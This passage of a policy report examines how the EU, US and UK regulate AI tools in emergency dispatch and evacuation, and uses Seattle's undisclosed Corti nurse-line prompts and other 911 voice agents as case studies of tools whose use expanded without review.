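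The Commission also exempts a display that shows an on-site commander casualties' locations and body temperatures, because it presents facts without ranking anyone. The exemption would probably end if the vendor added a button that sorted the casualties by urgency.

Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies for the exemption. They must document this assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. Under the draft guidelines, a provider can't earn the exemption simply by requiring a human in the process, or by splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules, because authorities will assess modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

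### What a high-risk tool has to show, and to whom

Most tools under point 5(d) can go on sale without approval from an outside body. The provider checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the system. Triage software that qualifies as a medical device usually needs a certificate from an independent examiner, called a notified body, and the EU's medical device rules require a clinical evaluation. Software that ranks whole districts for rescue can therefore go on sale without the outside examination that software advising on one patient's chest pain may need.

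Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum. The provider must state the level in the instructions for use. Other articles require the provider to set pass marks before testing and to use test data that represent the people and setting the system is meant for. These rules do not forbid synthetic scenarios, which are well suited to checking whether a system meets its pass marks in rare cases. But a provider with only synthetic scenarios would struggle to show that its tests represent real incidents.

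Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. These requirements are sensible, but a provider can meet them without showing that staff know when to disagree with the tool, something MADLAD's dispatchers apparently did not know.

The agency that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained people who have the authority to intervene, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. Under Article 27, public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must cover how and how often they will use the system,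 which groups it will affect, how it could harm them, and what staff will do if something goes wrong. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring written operating limits, though an agency could complete the assessment without any performance data.

National market surveillance authorities can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. If one company built both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, the EU's AI Office generally has that power instead. Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

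### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of tool | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New tool listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| New tool that is high-risk as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
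| Tool for public authorities, on the market before these dates | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Other tool on the market before these dates | Only if its design changes significantly |

If a provider sold or put into service at least one unit of a tool's type and model before the deadline, it can keep selling new copies under the old rules. This rewards vendors for launching early and then leaving the design unchanged, which is a poor incentive for software that needs updating. The MADLAD researchers retrained their model twice in less than four years, and the Omnibus does not settle whether such retraining is a significant change in design. An agency that buys a tool before 2030 can avoid the problem by writing the high-risk requirements into its contract.

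### Testing on live emergencies

Article 60 lets providers test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. A national authority must approve the test plan, but if it does not respond within 30 days, the plan is considered approved unless national law provides otherwise. Staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. A test may last up to six months, with a possible extension of up to six more.

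A year is too short for the trials needed in dispatch. MADLAD took almost four years and was still too small, and the Copenhagen trial ran for 16 months.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* sets out the EU AI Act's requirement that people give informed consent before taking part in a test. A woman whose husband has just collapsed can't study an information sheet, and he can't consent at all. The Act makes an exception where asking for consent would prevent the test, but only for law enforcement. MADLAD wrote to patients afterwards and removed those who declined, which would not meet this requirement. EU medical device law already lets researchers seek consent later in emergencies, so tools that are medical devices may be easier to test than those that are not.

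A silent trial is less intrusive, but the Act does not make clear whether the callers count as test subjects. Article 60 covers only testing before a system goes on the market. Once a provider has certified its own tool and sold it, an agency can therefore use it on every caller without asking for consent, although the agency may have to tell people that it does so. As a result, the law may make it harder to test a tool carefully on emergency calls than to use it routinely.

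### Acting first and asking afterwards

Floods and fires may not leave time for a conformity assessment, so Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a market surveillance authority allow a high-risk system into service for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment. When there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, civil protection authorities may put a particular system into service without authorisation, provided they request authorisation during or after the use without undue delay. Recital 130 explains that new technology can matter greatly for people's lives and health in exceptional situations.

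The derogation changes the order of the paperwork more than the standard the system must meet. The authority may grant authorisation only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and oversight. An agency that first tried a tool during a flood, with no test records or documentation, would probably be refused authorisation afterwards.

If the authority refuses authorisation under Article 46, the agency must stop using the system immediately and discard all its results and outputs. This cannot reverse an evacuation that has already happened, and deleting the outputs could destroy the evidence investigators need to establish whether the tool sent boats to the wrong streets. A civil protection agency that expects to use Article 46 should therefore prepare its test file in advance and agree with the authority on what record it may keep. Ambulance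 services and hospitals should not assume that the provision covers them, since it names only law enforcement and civil protection authorities.

### The United States: devices, federal agencies and everyone else

No single American law covers emergency AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease, but Congress exempted some decision support in 2016. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

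1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

Software for urgent decisions is hard to fit under the fourth condition, because a professional with seconds to act can't check its reasoning. The FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support treated time-critical software as outside the exemption for this reason. In January 2026 the agency relaxed other parts of the guidance, including those on software that offers only one recommendation, but kept its concern about urgent decisions. An alert like Copenhagen's would have trouble meeting the fourth condition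 even if time were not short, because it did not show the words that had triggered it. The third condition is also a problem, because many American call-takers are not health care professionals.

Software that fails these conditions needs FDA authorisation only if it is a medical device. Software that recognises cardiac arrest plausibly is one, but software that only chooses the nearest free ambulance is not. The evidence the FDA asks for depends on the software's risk and on what similar products exist. For software that reads patient data, developers usually submit results from real patient records, and scenario tests alone would rarely be enough. The FDA can also order a recall.

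Federal agencies follow separate rules, set out in Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memo applies to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as health, safety or access to government services. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and write an impact assessment. It must then monitor the system, train its operators and provide human oversight. The testing could include scenarios, but the memo sets no pass mark.

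An agency that can't comply must stop using the system. However, the agency writes the test and judges the result itself, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The memo also exempts small pilots that meet certain conditions.

Neither set of rules covers most of what a 911 centre buys. States, counties and cities run the centres, and physician medical directors usually approve the protocols for medical calls. Some cities require a public vote on certain technologies, as Seattle does under its surveillance ordinance. Elsewhere, a centre's director may be able to approve a tool alone. Ramos lists litigation, preventable harm and lasting loss of public trust among the consequences of rushed adoption, and fear of these consequences restrains many centres more than any approval rule does.

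In 2013, a federal court found that New York City's emergency plans discriminated against people with disabilities, partly because the city had not planned adequately for evacuating them from tall buildings. An agency whose software ignored residents who can't use stairs could face a similar lawsuit.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, regulations from 2002 class software that helps diagnose or treat patients as a medical device, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them. The regulations are based on older EU law, which puts much stand-alone software in the lowest risk class, where the manufacturer declares its own compliance and registers the product. A triage tool may therefore need an outside certificate in France but not in England. The UK government said in 2022 that it would move more software into higher classes.

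In England, two health service safety standards fill part of the gap. DCB0129 binds manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 binds the organisations that deploy it. Both the manufacturer and the deploying organisation must appoint a clinician responsible for safety, keep a hazard log and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. Scenario tests are useful for the hazard log, which should cover rare failures. DCB0160 also requires the ambulance service to examine its own setting, so a vendor's benchmark is not enough.

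Outside health care, the most relevant rule may be public bodies' duty to consider how their decisions affect people by race, sex, age and disability, among other characteristics. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. The same duty would apply to a council that used software to rank neighbourhoods for evacuation. The council would have to investigate whether the software might be biased, but the duty does not require a particular level of accuracy.

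### What model providers and vendors forbid

A company that sells access to a language model can restrict its use by contract, whatever the law allows. The major providers have drawn these restrictions differently:

- **OpenAI's** usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas that include medicine, critical infrastructure and essential government services. They also prohibit tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.
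- **Anthropic's** policy of September 2025 requires review by a qualified professional for health care uses, but only where the output goes to consumers. A tool that advises trained dispatchers would fall outside that requirement.
- **Google's** terms for developers using its Gemini models have barred clinical practice and any use that needs clearance from a medical device regulator. Human review does not lift that ban.
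- **Meta's** policy for Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download, prohibits uses connected with operating critical infrastructure where they present a risk of death or injury.

Providers can revise these terms at any time, so an agency needs to check the current version when it signs and at each renewal. None of the four policies requires test results from a customer. Human review satisfies OpenAI's rule on high-stakes decisions even if the reviewer accepts every suggestion. OpenAI can enforce its terms by closing an account within minutes, but Meta can't switch off a copy of Llama running on an agency's own computers.

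Companies that sell finished emergency products, such as Intrado, make promises about human control as well. In the EU, these promises help define a product's intended purpose, along with its instructions and advertising, so a vendor that advertises automatic triage can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a disclaimer.

An agency that puts a general-purpose product to a high-risk use can become its provider under Article 25 of the Act and take on all the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, explain known failures and give technical access for testing. But the Omnibus releases the original provider from these obligations if it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A vendor's ban on emergency use can therefore also leave the agency without the evidence it needs to comply.

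Researchers who publish benchmarks have no comparable power, because a warning in a paper binds nobody unless it is also in the licence. Chen and colleagues describe a "fundamental gap" between understanding a disaster request and producing a plan that software can carry out. Specialists in remote sensing and disaster management reviewed the benchmark's questions and answers twice, but they did not review any product. A vendor who cites the benchmark's top score as evidence that its evacuation software is ready would be misusing the result, though no rule specifically forbids it.

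### One evacuation tool under all the rules

Suppose a regional civil protection agency connects a general language model to flood forecasts, road closures and a register of residents who need help to leave home. The tool suggests which streets to send the next rescue boats to, and a duty officer decides. Its developers tested it on 2,000 synthetic floods, and its suggestions matched experts' priorities in 92% of them.

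| Rule | Does it cover the tool? | Would the 2,000 synthetic floods be enough? | Who could stop the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Probably, once they apply | No, unless the agency could show that they represent real floods | The agency or a market surveillance authority |
| EU emergency derogation | Yes, during an imminent threat to life | No, the tool must still meet the Act's requirements | The same authority, by refusing authorisation |
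| FDA device rules | Only if it ranks patients by medical need | Rarely | The FDA, if the tool is a device |
| OMB memo | Only if a federal agency uses it | Unlikely, because testing must reflect real-world outcomes | That agency's own officials |
| US state and local rules | Depends on the place | Often no standard exists | The agency's head, elected officials or a court |
| UK device and health service rules | Only if it is used in the care of patients | No | The MHRA or the health service body using it |
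| UK equality duty | Yes, if a public body uses it | Only if the agency also checked for bias | A court |
| Model provider's terms | Yes | The provider asks for no evidence | The provider |

Under EU law, whether a tool counts as high-risk can depend on how its output is used. A tool that ranks streets to decide where rescue boats go first is probably high-risk, because it sets priorities for dispatching an emergency service. If it ranks the same streets for evacuation warnings sent by text message, it may not be high-risk, because no one is being dispatched. The agency could claim an exemption by arguing that the ranking only prepares for the officer's decision, but the register weakens that argument. A tool that uses residents' health or mobility to judge how urgently each one needs help is probably profiling them, which rules out the exemption.

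An American county could run the same tool without outside approval. The FDA does not regulate a tool that ranks streets instead of patients, and the federal memo does not bind the county. The contract with the model provider might be the only written restriction, and an officer's review of each suggestion would satisfy a policy like OpenAI's.

The rules are weakest when staff use an ordinary chatbot instead of a tool built for emergency response. A duty officer might paste a list of flooded streets into one at two in the morning and ask which to clear first. In the EU, this might make the agency the provider of a high-risk system, even though nobody decided that it should be. In practice, no authority would find out unless someone kept the conversation. An agency can prevent this only with its own rule on which software staff may consult during an incident and who can approve an exception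 at night.

The model provider could also cut off the tool while the boats are out, by suspending the account, changing its terms or retiring the model. None of these rules guarantees an agency continued access during an emergency. The agency has to secure access in its contract or run a model on its own computers, and it still needs staff who can rank the streets without a model.

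## When a tool is used beyond what was tested or reviewed

Most approval rules apply when an agency buys or launches a tool, so an agency that later uses the tool for a different job may not need new approval. The Seattle Fire Department began using software from the Danish company Corti in tests of whether it could recognise cardiac arrest. The department now uses Corti's software to advise dispatchers which 911 callers do not need an ambulance immediately.

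### From cardiac arrest to a nurse line

The main account is Beekman's (2026) Seattle Times article, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*. Before the pandemic, Corti listened to Seattle calls to test whether its software could detect the symptoms of cardiac arrest. Danish research at the time suggested the software could do this faster than dispatchers, but with more false alarms. The Copenhagen trial later found no clear benefit from showing dispatchers such alerts. In 2019 the department and Corti signed a data-sharing agreement that let the company develop its software on real 911 calls. The agreement describes an application that would analyse voices, detect intonation and filter out background noise.

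In the same year, a technology officer in the city government warned the department about the experiment. According to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), she knew of research in which AI had repeated or worsened bias by race and gender, and she worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but little apparently came of them. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that her memo mentioned accents and disabilities. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-writer Decca Muldowney point out in their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, that speech software works better for some people than for others, so developers need to test it on each accent that callers use.

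Around that time, the department rebuilt its call-taking process with Corti's software. Assistant Chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that the department at first used the AI only to check completed calls. Staff can review a small percentage of medical calls, while the software can quickly check many more to see whether dispatchers asked the right questions. A mistake here might lead to unfair feedback for a dispatcher, but it can't delay the ambulance because it has already left.

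Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* (2026) reports that the city and its ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), then opened a nurse line in February 2022. Dispatchers transfer callers with minor problems to nurses in Texas, who can give advice, arrange virtual care, send an Uber to take the patient to a clinic, or order an ambulance.

In December 2023 the department turned on live prompts. The software now monitors every 911 medical call and sends the dispatcher a message when it classifies one as suitable for the nurse line. The department confirmed in late May 2026, two months after The Seattle Times began asking, that it had not told callers about this or put it through any public review. The city also did not assess the prompts under its surveillance ordinance, which requires review of technology that observes or analyses people in ways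 likely to raise concerns about social justice.

### What the department knows about the prompts

In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the company's technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. In May 2026 a department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32%.

The corrected figure doesn't show whether callers are better off. If dispatchers had been sending a hypothetical 1,000 callers a year to the nurse line, they would now send 1,320. The extra 320 might all have sore throats, or a few might have early sepsis. Lombard said the department has no metrics to share on how the AI affects callers' outcomes. Some of the increase may also come from the department's growing call load rather than from the prompts.

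The stated aim of the prompts was to make dispatchers more consistent in using the nurse line. Sayre acknowledged at a symposium in 2025 that they did not. Referrals can easily rise while dispatchers become less consistent. Suppose one dispatcher refers 5% of callers and another refers 15%. If both refer 32% more, their rates become 6.6% and 19.8%, and the gap between them grows from 10 percentage points to about 13.

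At the same symposium, Sayre said that "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it for higher-acuity calls, those from sicker patients. The published results show only that the software runs on live calls and that referrals rose after its introduction. They don't show that it picks the right callers among people with minor problems. Even if they did, sicker patients have different warning signs, and a delay could harm them more.

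The department and Corti both reply that people make the decisions. Lombard said the dispatcher "still has the ultimate authority" and faces no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti said a trained dispatcher makes every determination under the department's protocols, and that the increase in referrals was in line with those protocols. Both replies may be accurate, but a protocol can allow a referral without requiring it, so the software could change who goes to the nurse line without anyone breaking a rule. The department has not published how often dispatchers follow the prompts. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers who were equally free to disagree usually followed the tool.

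### The death of Pamela Hogan

In 2022 Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 and was sent to the nurse line. She called back several times and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, but never received care. She was later found dead in her apartment. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that her estate sued the city and AMR, and that AMR settled in the summer of 2026.

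Hogan's transfer happened at least a year before the live prompts began, so the prompts did not cause it. Some accounts do not make this clear. For example, OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, links the software to delayed responses and at least one wrongful death lawsuit. The lawsuit Beekman describes is over Hogan's death.

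Her case does show what can happen when a prompt wrongly diverts a caller. Until 2022, AMR generally faced penalties if its ambulances arrived late. That year the department exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from time standards and tracking. When councilmembers asked about these calls in September 2026, Fire Chief Harold Scoggins said they "are now out of our system". Some other cities with nurse lines track these waits and set time standards for them.

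The lack of tracking also makes the software's mistakes hard to find. UW Department of Emergency Medicine's *Data system gives EMS leaders real-time insight into 911 response* (2026) describes a new system that links Seattle's dispatch data to paramedics' patient records. It should help researchers study patients whom paramedics treat, but callers sent to the nurse line may never see a paramedic, so evaluators would also need records from AMR, hospitals and death certificates. As with missed cardiac arrests, it would take about 300 independent referrals without serious harm to show that the rate of serious harm is below 1%.

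### The city's response

The City Council's public safety committee questioned the department in September 2026. Its chair, Bob Kettle, wants the city to track waits for nurse-ordered ambulances and consider time standards. Scoggins said AMR would have to agree, and the company signed a new five-year contract in 2025.

Scoggins also told the committee that the prompts depend on the caller's words and on "the pace, the tone, the tenor". An accent or a speech disability can affect all of these, which makes the 2019 memo more relevant. City officials say that dispatchers are trained to be fair, according to NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary written partly with AI tools. But a dispatcher who handles one call at a time cannot tell whether the software sends prompts more often for callers with a certain accent. The department could check for this by replaying recorded calls and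 comparing the prompts with clinicians' judgements for each group of callers.

After the memo became public in November, experts called on the city to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation. The University of Washington is already evaluating the software. NewsBreak names UW Medicine as the evaluator and reports no results or timetable so far. It also reports that the mayor's office has promised a public update in early 2027 on all the city's uses of AI.

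The case for a pause is strong because dispatchers could still use the nurse line without the prompts, as they did for almost two years. If the prompts free ambulances for sicker patients, a pause would lose that benefit, but nobody has measured it. The city could instead show the prompts on a random half of calls and follow the patients in both groups. This would produce the comparison the department lacks, provided AMR shares its records of wait times.

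### Why the new use escaped review

| Use in Seattle | What the software judges | Likely harm from a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests | Whether the patient is in cardiac arrest | None, if nobody acts on the result |
| Checks of completed calls | Whether the dispatcher asked the right questions | Unfair feedback |
| Live prompts since December 2023 | Whether a nurse can handle the call | A sick patient waits hours for an ambulance |
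| Sayre's proposed next step | The same question for higher-acuity calls | A sicker patient waits |

Evidence that software can recognise cardiac arrest is poor evidence that it can choose which callers to refer to a nurse line. Recognising cardiac arrest involves looking for signs of one condition, and a false alarm sends an unnecessary ambulance. To suggest the nurse line safely, the software must rule out every serious condition the caller might have, and a wrong suggestion can keep an ambulance from someone who needs one.

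Corti's publicity made the uses harder to tell apart. In its 2021 press release about the Seattle launch, Corti described its platform as analysing live calls and alerting staff to critical illnesses such as cardiac arrest. Its chief executive later wrote that AI had given dispatch systems in cities like Seattle real-time support since 2019. But the department says it used no AI during live calls until the nurse-line prompts.

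Seattle had review procedures and used them for other technology. Fifteen months before the prompts began, Garcia and Jones's *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (2022) examined the fire department's dispatch software, which recommends what kind of unit to send. The department later invited public comment on up to three drones, with a draft impact report and four information sessions, and estimated that it would have used the drones 2,589 times in 2025 (Seattle Fire Department, *Seattle Fire proposes new technology for fire, medical and rescue responses*, 2026). The City of Seattle's *AI & Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers another Corti product, an app that transcribes conversations between paramedics and patients. The city also gave an office chatbot more scrutiny than the prompts. It tested the chatbot with 500 employees and surveyed users, and the new mayor, Katie Wilson, then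 paused its wider rollout (KNKX, *Mayor Wilson pumps the brakes on Seattle AI chatbot adoption*, 2026).

The drones, the transcription app and the chatbot came to the city as separate projects. But the prompts were a new function from a supplier whose software the dispatchers already used, which may be why nobody asked whether they needed a new review.

### New Orleans and Snohomish County

ComplianceHub (2026) reports that an automated voice agent in New Orleans had answered one category of incoming 911 calls since 2023 without telling callers, and that city officials confirmed this on 6 August 2026 after a social media post spread widely. ComplianceHub is a compliance website rather than an established news outlet, so its account needs confirmation. If the account is right, New Orleans gave its software more authority than Seattle did, because no person was on the line to overrule it when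 the call began.

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, sets a clearer limit on its AI. People answer every 911 call, and a voice agent called Ava answers the separate non-emergency line. The county's executive director explained this publicly and let a television crew make a test call, as FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* shows. Ava has handled more than 220,000 calls since 2024. Callers to that line could previously wait 10 to 15 minutes. According to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*, Ava transfers emergencies to a dispatcher immediately, and callers can ask for a person.

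This arrangement is safer than New Orleans's, but it still depends on software to recognise emergencies reported on the wrong line. The number of calls Ava has handled doesn't show how many emergencies it missed. A similar system in Craighead County, Arkansas, passes callers to a person when they use words such as "breathing" or "fire", but a caller can easily report a car crash without using either word. Taylor reports in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* that the system early on told some people reporting crashes to file a report online, although dispatchers would have sent an officer.

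KIRO 7 reports that Ava worked so well in Snohomish that the county is now also helping its maker, Aurelian, pilot a second tool, Cora, on emergency calls. Cora takes notes, suggests questions and checks that the dispatcher has collected the necessary information, but it doesn't speak to callers. This is a cautious start, and the county has been open about it. Cora still needs its own tests, because Ava's record with noise complaints is no evidence that Cora helps a dispatcher handle a call about a choking child.

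### Which remedies would have worked

The most direct remedy is to require new approval whenever a tool's purpose changes. Seattle now has a version of this rule in its newer AI policy, which came after the prompts began. The Urbanist reports that the policy requires employees to complete a racial equity review before they use AI in a new way. That should cover Sayre's proposed move to higher-acuity calls. It would not apply to existing uses, but the mayor's office has said it will develop a framework for reassessing AI that the city authorised earlier.

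Such a rule needs a definition of "new" that a busy manager can't dispute. Otherwise, the department could say that the prompts just continued its existing support for dispatchers. A better rule would name specific events, such as the first time software gives advice during a call, covers a new group of patients or suggests a slower response. Routine retraining would not count, so an agency could keep its model current without seeking approval each time. Someone outside the department should decide doubtful cases.

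Review alone would not have been enough. The technology officer identified the risk in 2019, four years before the prompts, but the department could proceed without acting on her advice. Requiring a named official outside the department to approve each new function in writing before it is turned on would make a memo like hers harder to ignore.

Public registers are inexpensive and would have helped people outside the department ask questions sooner, but they depend on the agency to keep them accurate. An entry reading "Corti, quality checks on medical calls" would have been true in 2022 and badly misleading by 2024. A useful register would therefore have a separate entry for each function, with the date it went live, the evidence for it and the date of its last review. The go-live dates would also have settled the conflict between Corti's publicity and the department's account of when live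 use began.

A register would not reach most callers. A recorded notice at the start of every 911 call would waste seconds that matter in a cardiac arrest, and it wouldn't offer a real choice because, as University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo told Beekman, people call 911 because they have to. Calo also argues that someone wrongly routed out of the 911 system has a right to know how it happened. The dispatcher could tell callers about the software when transferring them, since those calls are supposed to be non-urgent, and explain how to get back to 911 if they feel worse. The department could also keep each prompt with the call record so that patients or their families can later find out whether software played a part.

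Independent audits can find problems that a department has come to tolerate. Seattle Mayor Wilson paused an expansion of the city's police cameras and commissioned New York University's Policing Project to audit data governance and privacy. South Seattle Emerald's *Wilson Restarts Police Camera Expansion* (2026) reports that the auditors found unwritten, informal and draft policies and made 19 recommendations. Kettle said he had known about the draft policies as early as mid-2024. The mayor's office released the audit on 9 November 2026, and Wilson announced the next day that the expansion would go ahead. The city has already reconnected some cameras, but most of the recommendations may take up to six months to carry out.

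The camera audit cost about $233,000, nearly as much as the roughly $260,000 a year that the Fire Department pays Corti. Smaller centres could hardly afford such an audit alone, but those using the same product could share the cost of a common audit and check their own callers' outcomes separately. An audit of the nurse-line prompts would need a different focus from the camera audit, because reviewing data governance can't establish whether a patient needed an ambulance. The University of Washington has the medical expertise to examine that, but its emergency medicine department already works with the Fire Department on the dispatch data system. The city should therefore publish the evaluation's methods and let outside researchers check the results.
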